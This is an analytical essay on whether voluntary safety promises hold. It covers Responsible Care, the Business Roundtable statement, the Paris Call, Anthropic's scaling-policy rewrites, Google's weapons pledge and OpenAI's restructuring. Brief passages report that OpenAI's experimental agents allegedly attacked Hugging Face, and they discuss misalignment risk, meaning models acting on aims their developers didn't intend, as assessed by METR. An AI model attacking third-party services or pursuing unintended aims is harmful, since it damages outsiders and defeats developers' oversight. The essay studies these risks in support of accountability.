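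Companies that join a programme may differ from those that stay out in ways that also affect their pollution. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to remove this bias in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), which covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They predicted each company's decision to join from the characteristics of other firms in its industry, assuming that these characteristics don't directly affect pollution at the company's own plants. They estimated that taking part raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The estimate depends on that assumption, but its direction matches King and Lenox's result.

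The evidence on accidents is more encouraging. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same two researchers, estimated that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of an accident by roughly two-thirds. The difference may be that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and turns the public against the whole industry, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, companies kept the part of the promise that was already in their interest, and the programme helped them do it better.

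The association began to require certification by outside auditors in the 2000s. Some evidence that audits can help comes from ISO 14001, a voluntary international standard for environmental management. Outside auditors certify the companies that adopt it. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 American facilities and found that certified ones cut their emissions more than others did, even after accounting for each facility's earlier emissions and record of obeying the law. The auditors check that a company has a proper system for managing its environmental effects, but they don't set a limit on pollution, so it's a little surprising that certification made a difference.

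In August 2019, 181 members of the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, made a broader promise. They declared that they would lead their companies for the benefit of customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. This stated intention closely resembles the missions of AI companies.

For *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), the law scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita asked each signatory who had approved its decision to sign. Of the 48 that replied, 47 said their board had not approved it. A chief executive planning a major change of direction would normally want the board's approval, so most of these chief executives probably weren't planning one. For *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022), they read the governance documents of more than 100 signatories over the two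 years after the statement. Many companies had updated their guidelines, but the updates generally didn't improve the position of other stakeholders, and most companies still put shareholders first.

A company can treat its workers better without rewriting its guidelines, so in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal examined companies' conduct. They compared signatories with companies of similar size in the same industries and found that, in the years before the statement, the signatories had broken environmental and labour laws more often and paid more in penalties. This is evidence about which companies sign rather than the effect of signing, but it matches King and Lenox's finding that dirtier chemical companies were more likely to be members. A company with a poor record has more to gain from a public promise, and an outsider who takes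 a signature as evidence of good character could be badly wrong.

### Does a code change what developers decide?

A company's promise also has to influence the people who write its software. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the influence of the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body. The researchers asked 63 students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 imagined situations at work, and told some of them to consider the code when deciding. The researchers observed no effect on the answers.

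This is the only study here that isolates the effect of a promise by controlling who saw it. But the participants had nothing at stake, and 168 people are too few to rule out a small effect. The experiment tested a brief reminder, and an employer that trained its staff to follow a code and dismissed those who broke it might well get a different result.

### Where voluntary programmes worked

The most impressive example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies founded after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island to inspect one another's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees described it in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). He chose the title because a serious accident at one plant could close down the whole industry, so every company had a reason to care about the worst performer.

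The institute's inspectors visited and rated each plant, then reported the results to a meeting of chief executives, who could see which of their peers were doing badly. A plant's insurance could also depend on its standing with the institute. But peer pressure was not always enough. The institute warned the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the company changed only after federal regulators used their power to close the plant in 1987, when they learned that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then criticised the managers to the company's board, and the top executives left.

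In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found a similar pattern in a much larger sample. They studied American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had committed to police themselves. Sites were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely to if they had a poor record. But they were also more likely to follow through when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment, perhaps because those companies wanted to improve.

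Some voluntary promises become enforceable once a company signs. In 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. More than 200 clothing brands then signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, though no law required them to. They agreed to pay for independent inspections of their suppliers, publish the results and stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs. Two international union federations also signed, and could take a brand to arbitration if it broke the agreement. They did so, and one brand settled for $2.3 million in 2018. By then the factories had fixed well over 80% of the hazards that inspectors had first identified.

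Companies can meet a voluntary target through changes they had already made or would have made anyway. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to halve their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 1995. About 1,300 companies took part, and releases reached the target a year early. But the baseline was three years before the programme began, so some of the reduction had already happened. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon (1999) credited the programme with substantial reductions by chemical companies, whereas Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna (2007) found that emissions would have fallen anyway. The 52% average for the White House commitments also includes things companies did before they signed.

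The programmes with the best results had inspectors from outside the company, and companies stood to lose something if the inspectors were dissatisfied. Promises by AI companies mostly have neither feature. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that the developers design their own commitments, define the risks, choose the criteria and make revisions unilaterally. AI developers share the nuclear industry's fear that one company's disaster could bring strict rules for all of them, which might eventually give them a reason to inspect one another. But nuclear companies mostly sold electricity in separate areas and could show each other their mistakes fairly safely, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers, and a rival's inspector would see their most valuable secrets.

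### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, governments and companies made new promises in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six governments and ten companies. The list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the company Sakana AI. The other nine companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that Google, Meta, the United States and China had not signed.

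Frontier developers' clearest promise was to put in place mechanisms to stop their models' operations, including during training and when only staff are using them. A developer with no such mechanism would be recognisably in breach, though an employee would probably have to reveal it. The promise covers only operations "within their control", so it doesn't apply to copies of a model whose weights the developer has already released.

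The promise on outside testing is much weaker. Developers promise to support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that lets nobody test its models today could argue it is already complying. Stelling and colleagues gave less credit for this kind of language in the Seoul frameworks because an observer can't tell in advance what the company will do.

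The signatories also agreed to publish their evaluation findings in a standard format and create a shared public repository. The repository is potentially the most useful part, because anyone could check whether it exists. But the declaration sets no date for it, and lets signatories leave out sensitive findings without specifying who decides which ones are sensitive. Governments promised employees confidential channels for reporting dangers. These could partly substitute for inspections, because employees often know about a broken promise long before outsiders do.

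*Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), as posted by the Élysée (the French presidency), lists "verification" (a word the Canadian version omits) among the areas that urgently need results. But the declaration names no one to verify that signatories keep their promises and sets no penalty for breaking them. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, told reporters that the declaration lacks enforcement power.

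The declaration cites the Seoul commitments as part of its groundwork, and five of the nine companies signed those too. One of the five, Mistral, hadn't published a safety framework ten months after the Seoul deadline, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still recommending that it publish one. The Paris Call didn't require Mistral to meet its Seoul commitments before signing. Governments could still add a deadline for the first published evaluations and have them checked by the international network of AI testing institutes that the declaration already mentions. Without a deadline, a company that has published nothing by the end of 2027 can say it is still working on its evaluations.

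## What happens to a promise when keeping it becomes costly?

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training before ever having to keep it. From September 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to pause training whenever its models' abilities exceeded what its safety measures could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, has no such general rule.

Anthropic had already loosened its promise by then. In October 2024 it retained its commitment not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, but instead of relying on tests fixed in advance, staff would argue case by case that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. Early signs that a model could copy itself no longer put it straight into level 3 and led only to more tests and faster preparation. Anthropic also disclosed that in the policy's first year it had finished one round of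 tests three days late and had left basic techniques for getting a model's best performance out of some tests. The company thought these lapses posed minimal risk. It responded to the late tests partly by allowing six months between rounds instead of three.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard so that it no longer covered threats from sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state. Eight days later, it applied the standard for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4. The change may have been minor, as Anthropic said, but a company that can change a standard just before having to meet it has some control over whether it passes.

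The old policy did change what the company built. To meet level 3, Anthropic developed better classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers for help with chemical or biological weapons. The company says it did this alone and at reasonable cost. But according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), it also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier.

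### When Anthropic would still stop

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. Both depend on its competitors and on whether a model is "highly capable", meaning that it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

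| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | To match or exceed those competitors' safety | Yes, until it does |
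| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| Anthropic is in a close race, and at least one serious competitor is careless | No promise to delay | No |

The first three situations come from an appendix to the policy. The fourth is the one they leave out, and it worries Anthropic most because the company expects it may have to compete with developers whose protections are weak. Unlike the 2023 promise, the 2026 promise doesn't cover that situation.

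Anthropic decides for itself whether the evidence is "clear" or "strong". Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision. If they want to go ahead largely because other developers already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the risk report containing that argument. This process could stop a dangerous project, but only if people appointed by the company or its trustees are willing to stop it.

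The later versions changed less. Version 3.1, in April 2026, made explicit that Anthropic can pause whenever it sees fit, but Anthropic already had that freedom and the change created no obligation. Version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In early December, Anthropic's policy page listed version 3.4 as current, in force since 8 July.

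### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic gives three reasons for the rewrite. The first is that test results turned out to be ambiguous. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that they are clearly safe, but passing doesn't show that they are dangerous either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. The second is that governments, especially in Washington, had become more interested in competition than in safety rules. The third is that no company could meet the highest security levels alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protection against top-priority operations by the most capable states is "currently not possible".

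The third reason is an odd argument for removing a promise to pause, because the rule was meant to stop a company from training a dangerous model it can't protect from theft. Anthropic could have kept the rule and accepted that it might have to stop for a long time. To its credit, it decided against making the higher levels easy to meet because that would go against the spirit of the policy, but the version it chose also lets it continue training.

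Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode included the rewrite in a list of Anthropic's decisions that he thought conflicted with its public image. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list and the reply from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Calvin objected that the company had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He also listed safety decisions that he considers very costly to the company, including its strong filters against biological misuse. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and has both praised and criticised Anthropic, agrees that these decisions were costly but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

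Pausing training has become far more expensive since 2023, when Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's cash at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at about $800 billion. Those payments are spread over years, and customers would keep paying for existing models during a pause. Still, a company that has committed about six times its cash to computing power has a strong reason to keep using that power.

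### Two developers who would both prefer to stop

Anthropic calls its difficulty a "collective action problem". In a simple example, two developers, A and B, each decide whether to pause for safety work. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for each developer.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A continues | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

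If B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. Whatever B does, A does better by continuing, and the same is true of B. So both continue and get 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had paused.

Suppose a regulator charges each developer a penalty p for continuing. Continuing is now worth 4 − p if the other pauses and 1 − p if it doesn't, so pausing is better in both cases once p is above 1. With a penalty of 1.5, for example, continuing is worth 2.5 compared with 3 for pausing if the other pauses, and −0.5 compared with 0 if it doesn't. A regulator that catches only half of all violations needs a penalty above 2 to have the same effect on average. If the penalty applies only to A, A pauses, B continues, and A ends up with nothing. A developer fears roughly this outcome when one country regulates and another doesn't.

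A bare promise to pause leaves these numbers as they are, apart from any damage to the reputation of a developer that breaks it. Repetition can help. If A and B face the same choice every year, each can threaten never to pause again after the other breaks an agreement. Keeping the agreement is then worth 3 every year, while breaking it brings 4 once and 1 a year afterwards. Let δ be how much a developer values each year compared with the one before. Keeping the agreement pays if

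3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3. A developer that values next year at least a third as much as this one could keep the agreement without any regulator. But a developer that expects this year's lead to decide the whole race will care little about later years. The threat is also empty if the two can't see what the other is training.

The 4 for continuing alone is debatable too, because the developer that races ahead could also suffer in a disaster. If its leaders took that seriously enough to value the outcome at 2, each developer would want to pause as long as it trusted the other to do the same. They would need reliable evidence of each other's conduct more than the threat of a penalty. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if every other company and country took part. His statement fits both versions of the example,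 since everyone prefers 3 to 1 in both. We therefore can't tell from such statements whether evidence would be enough or developers would also need the threat of a penalty.

### Would a lone pause make the world less safe?

A developer that pauses alone loses money and influence. Anthropic claims that the pause could also hurt the rest of the world. If one developer stopped while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

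A pause makes the world more dangerous only if it increases the risk from rivals by more than it reduces the risk from the developer that stops. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful developer adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe and its rivals add 3, for a total of 4. If the careful developer pauses, its 1 point disappears, so the total risk falls unless its rivals' share rises to 4 or more.

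Rivals' share could rise because customers switch to less careful companies, whose extra revenue pays for more computers. It could also rise because the careful developer discovers fewer safety methods for others to copy, or has less influence on laws. Amodei told Calvin that his strategy of setting an example works much better for a company at the frontier.

But Anthropic could pause training without leaving the market, and researchers could keep studying the models that customers already use. A pause might even reduce the risk from rivals, who are racing partly because Anthropic is. When METR assessed the company's research in November 2026, Anthropic removed information that it said "could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic's methods can speed up its rivals, the risk of developing more of them is a reason to pause.

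The claim is also weakest in the cases that Anthropic's original promise covered. The pause applied when the company couldn't meet the safety requirements for its own model, which is when continuing would have been unusually risky. A rival with an equally dangerous model could still make a lone pause pointless, but Anthropic would need evidence about that rival, and it wrote in February 2026 that the situation "has not yet arisen". Any developer that considers itself more careful than the rest can make the same argument. I think the claim could be true of a long pause that makes a careful developer lose its place at the frontier, but Anthropic hasn't shown this for a pause of a few months.

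Version 3.0 offers a partial way to check. If Anthropic cites the risk from competitors to justify going ahead, it must discuss in its risk report how their models and safeguards compare with its own, and what it has done to encourage regulation.

### Anthropic reaches its own threshold

Anthropic replaced some of the old restrictions with disclosure. Every three to six months, it publishes a risk report that describes the dangers of its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify them. In the second report, published in August 2026, it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models acting on aims their developers didn't intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

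METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that part of the report in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Their conclusion is less reassuring because Anthropic is working to make its models more capable, and so is removing the protection METR mostly relied on.

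The report also covered the danger that AI will speed up AI research so much that people can't keep control of it. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. In the public version, the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

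METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

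*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) documents a change in Anthropic's position in its filings for investors. On 2 November the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

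Meeting the threshold did not trigger a pause. Under the policy, Anthropic plans to do the following:

- run ambitious research projects on security
- record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for threats
- assess its models' alignment systematically
- find weaknesses in its safeguards better than all the outsiders it pays to look for them
- report on this work, subject to outside review

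The company had started some of these before November. It launched the security projects by April, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met its goal for finding weaknesses on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic's policy describes such goals as public targets, "not hard commitments". The early result shows that a company can meet a goal nobody could enforce, although Anthropic designed the test itself.

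The outside review is a firmer requirement. Under version 3.0, at least one qualified reviewer must see the private text of any heavily redacted report that covers a highly capable model. The next report is due by mid-February 2027 on that version's timetable. The 10 November filing does not identify the future models that led Anthropic to its decision, and the company told investors it was still "evaluating the implications".

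Crossing the threshold is also part of Anthropic's business plan. Mowshowitz reads the original filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A company in that position has little reason to stop at the threshold.

### Google's weapons pledge

Google kept a costly promise for almost seven years before withdrawing it. In 2017 it began helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video. Thousands of employees signed a letter of protest in 2018, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced it wouldn't renew the contract. A week later it published its AI principles, which included a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

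That October, Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the necessary government certifications. The pledge therefore probably influenced the decision, but we can't tell whether Google would have won the contract, or even qualified for it.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the pledge. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, justified the new principles by citing global competition in AI and arguing that democracies should lead in AI. Five months later the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google and three other AI companies.

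No outsider had standing to stop the change. In 2018 Google's own staff effectively enforced their demand, because the company couldn't easily replace them. By April 2024 their position was weaker, and Google dismissed about 50 people after protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. The pledge was specific enough that anyone could recognise a breach, but Google could avoid breaching it by deleting the text before taking on work it prohibited.

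### OpenAI's fifth, and its clause about rivals

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", over four years, to a new team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team was to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that the team never came close to getting its 20%.

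Outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI was keeping its promise, because it didn't publish how much computing power it had secured, or whether the fifth was a share of its chips or of their running time. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise in full, the team's share would have shrunk as the company grew. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in 2023, it had promised the team 20, or 5 a year for four years. Once it was using 1,000 units a year, those 5 would be 0.5% of the total. OpenAI could also argue that it has until July 2027 to keep the promise. There was no single day on which it broke the promise, which probably made the promise easier to neglect.

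OpenAI weakened its safety framework more openly. The first version of the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause under which it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also commits to keeping its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

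In the two-developer example, this clause amounts to a promise to be careful as long as the other developer is. Such a promise can encourage restraint if both developers make it and can see each other's conduct. But the least careful developer can loosen everyone else's rules by acting first, and OpenAI judges for itself whether this has happened. The duty to announce an adjustment is valuable because making one without announcing it would be a recognisable breach.

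### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

On the day it published version 3.0, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over a different promise. Their contract, worth up to $200 million, barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets without human control. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave the company until the evening of 27 February to agree.

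Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain, a label normally meant for firms with links to foreign adversaries. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits. Anthropic told a court that the government's actions might cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year.

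Anthropic sued in March, in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction after finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic illegally for its public criticism. On 8 April, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the second law while it considered the case, and scheduled argument for May. Both decisions were interim, so neither settled whether the government may exclude a supplier for insisting on such limits.

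The refusal seems to have cost Anthropic less than it feared. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, the company had a cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, almost 20 times the contract's maximum value. The dispute also won it admirers, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. But Anthropic couldn't have counted on this when it refused.

### OpenAI pauses training

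OpenAI paused training in August 2026, the month after its experimental agents allegedly attacked Hugging Face. This is harder to count as a promise kept at a cost, because OpenAI might have paused without any promise. After such an incident, a developer has its own reasons to stop, such as finding the fault and limiting its legal exposure. The cost of a pause also depends on how long it lasts and how much of the company's work it covers, since a developer can keep selling its existing models and preparing its next ones.

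The pause is still useful evidence about Anthropic's claim. OpenAI remained a frontier developer in November, so a company can stop training for a while without losing that position.

### Why did some promises hold?

The amount of money at stake doesn't explain the difference. Anthropic risked billions over two contract clauses, while OpenAI could have afforded to give a research team the computers it had promised. Good character doesn't explain it very well either, since Anthropic kept one promise the same week it dropped another.

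A promise to pause training depends more on competitors than a promise to restrict how a company's own model is used. A pause is meant to reduce the danger to everyone, and rivals who continue training can undo much of its effect. When Anthropic refuses to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance, it keeps Claude out of that work even if a rival supplies another model. A company can therefore more easily convince itself that breaking a promise to pause is harmless, or even helpful. But Google's weapons pledge also restricted its own work, and its leaders still came to see it as an obstacle to national security.

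It probably also matters whether a company faces one public decision or many small ones. Anthropic had to answer the Pentagon's request by a set date, with employees, customers and journalists watching. It could have agreed, but its limits were in a contract, so it couldn't quietly rewrite them. OpenAI could let its promise of computing power lapse through many small refusals, each of which looked like an ordinary budget decision.

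There are too few cases to distinguish between these explanations, and the comparison favours recent promises. In 2020 Google's pledge would have seemed to be holding, because the company had withdrawn from a $10 billion competition and kept the pledge's text for two years. Anthropic's limits on military use have survived one major test, but a new chief executive or a worse year for revenue could test them again.

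No outsider forced a company to keep its word in any of these cases. The government punished Anthropic for keeping its promise, and the company went to court for protection.

### Calls to slow down

In September 2026, leaders of AI companies, including Amodei, called for a slowdown. The Future of Life Institute had made a similar call in March 2023, in an open letter asking all developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk signed the letter the same month he incorporated xAI, and no frontier developer announced a pause in response.

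Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, included a way to check compliance. Each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. He committed Anthropic to the plan regardless of what others did.

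Anthropic followed through in about a month. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff had begun receiving nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, along with company hardware and office space (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). It also gave up any veto over the publication of their risk analysis. This improved on earlier arrangements. Jurkovic and colleagues had worked only from Anthropic's internal report, under terms that let the company block their review, though it removed nothing. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account.

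In terms of the two-developer example, embedded evaluators make it more likely that someone will detect a violation, but they don't add a penalty. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time, whereas a bank can't expel a government supervisor. He also doubts METR's independence, since METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, or a family member, partner or housemate there, but not those who have friends there.

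METR can't compel Anthropic to do anything, as Gyges says. But he wrote a month before the evaluators started, and METR has since publicly contradicted the company, finding that Anthropic may have crossed its threshold earlier than it had acknowledged. An evaluator with no power to punish can still give regulators, customers and employees a reason to act.

Anthropic has not committed to the slowdown. Mowshowitz concludes from its filing that the company will host evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic's roadmap, published on 19 October, instead includes a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Outsiders can check whether Anthropic meets that date, but the company could meet it by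 publishing a document without slowing its research.

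## Can a charity's legal purpose bind OpenAI?

Google could delete its weapons pledge and Anthropic could rewrite its scaling policy because each company controlled its own text. OpenAI has less freedom to change its founding purpose because it is the legal purpose of a nonprofit that state attorneys general supervise. OpenAI has reorganised twice since 2015, and the second time two attorneys general got it to change its plans. That episode provides some evidence of how far a charitable purpose can constrain a frontier developer.

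### Who controlled OpenAI, and what could investors earn?

| Date | Who controlled the research | What investors could earn |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | The nonprofit's board | Nothing, since there were only donors |
| 2019 | The nonprofit's board, through a for-profit subsidiary | A capped multiple of their investment |
| November 2023 | The same board on paper, but staff and Microsoft got it to reverse a decision | A capped multiple, though Musk disputes this |
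| December 2024 (plan) | The board of a new PBC, without the nonprofit | Reportedly no cap |
| May 2025 (revised plan) | The nonprofit's board, through its control of the PBC | No cap |
| October 2025 | The nonprofit's board, which appoints the PBC's directors | No cap |

In a 2015 email, Sam Altman proposed an AI project whose technology "belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit". Not For Private Gain (2025) quotes the email in its open letter against OpenAI's restructuring. Altman and his co-founders, including Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, didn't want Google to be the company that built AGI. Donors gave the nonprofit $130.5 million, including about $38 million from Musk.

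By 2019 OpenAI believed it needed billions of dollars, so it set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that OpenAI's charter came before their financial interests. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the subsidiary, and those who did couldn't vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

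In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave, and Microsoft had offered to hire them. The employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. A law firm later concluded that the dismissal wasn't about the safety of OpenAI's products, so the crisis didn't test whether the mission would prevail over profit. But the board had every legal power it needed and still had to reinstate Altman, because its staff could take their knowledge to another company within a week.

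A year later, in December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the AI business, while the nonprofit would own shares in it and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's letter cited reports that recent investors had made their money conditional on the removal of the profit caps. The plan would also have moved decisions about AGI from directors supervised by the attorneys general to directors whom only shareholders could sue over the mission.

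Those officials were Kathy Jennings of Delaware, whose law governs the nonprofit, and Rob Bonta of California, where it holds assets. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Jennings began a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and an investment bank to examine the deal. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan and announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Jennings's office credits the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general, and OpenAI's announcement also mentioned talks with them.

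Neither official had sued, but the possibility of a lawsuit was probably enough, because investors are reluctant to put tens of billions of dollars into a company whose structure a judge might undo. This is the clearest case so far of a developer's declared purpose changing an expensive decision, and it depended on two officials who had the legal power to object.

### What the nonprofit gave up

The nonprofit kept control but lost its claim to all profits above the caps. When the restructuring closed in October 2025, the nonprofit received 26% of a company worth about $500 billion, while Microsoft held roughly 27% and employees and other investors held 47%, according to Dev Newsletter's *State of OpenAI 2026* (2026).

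Whether this was a good trade depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps would have let investors and employees take a total of $600 billion (an invented figure), with the rest going to the nonprofit. If OpenAI is worth V billion dollars, the nonprofit would have had V − 600 billion under the caps, or nothing if V is below 600. It now has 0.26V billion.

| Value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share at 26% |
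|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $811 billion | $211 billion | $211 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.4 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The nonprofit is better off if OpenAI becomes an ordinary giant company, and much worse off if AGI makes it richer than any company in history. The founders set up the nonprofit, and later the profit caps, with that second possibility in mind. The nonprofit also received a warrant, a right to further shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which would make up part of the difference.

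The removal of the caps supports Lévesque's conclusion that AI companies with very different structures "all ultimately move to the beat of the market". It is harder to explain by market pressure why the nonprofit kept control.

### What the attorneys general secured

OpenAI and the California Attorney General's Office set out their terms in a memorandum, and Delaware issued a statement with nearly the same commitments. The nonprofit has the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, but the memorandum doesn't describe that power as "sole", so other shareholders might have it too. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or create new shares that carry votes on directors. The nonprofit keeps these rights as long as it holds its special stock, which only its board can decide to give up.

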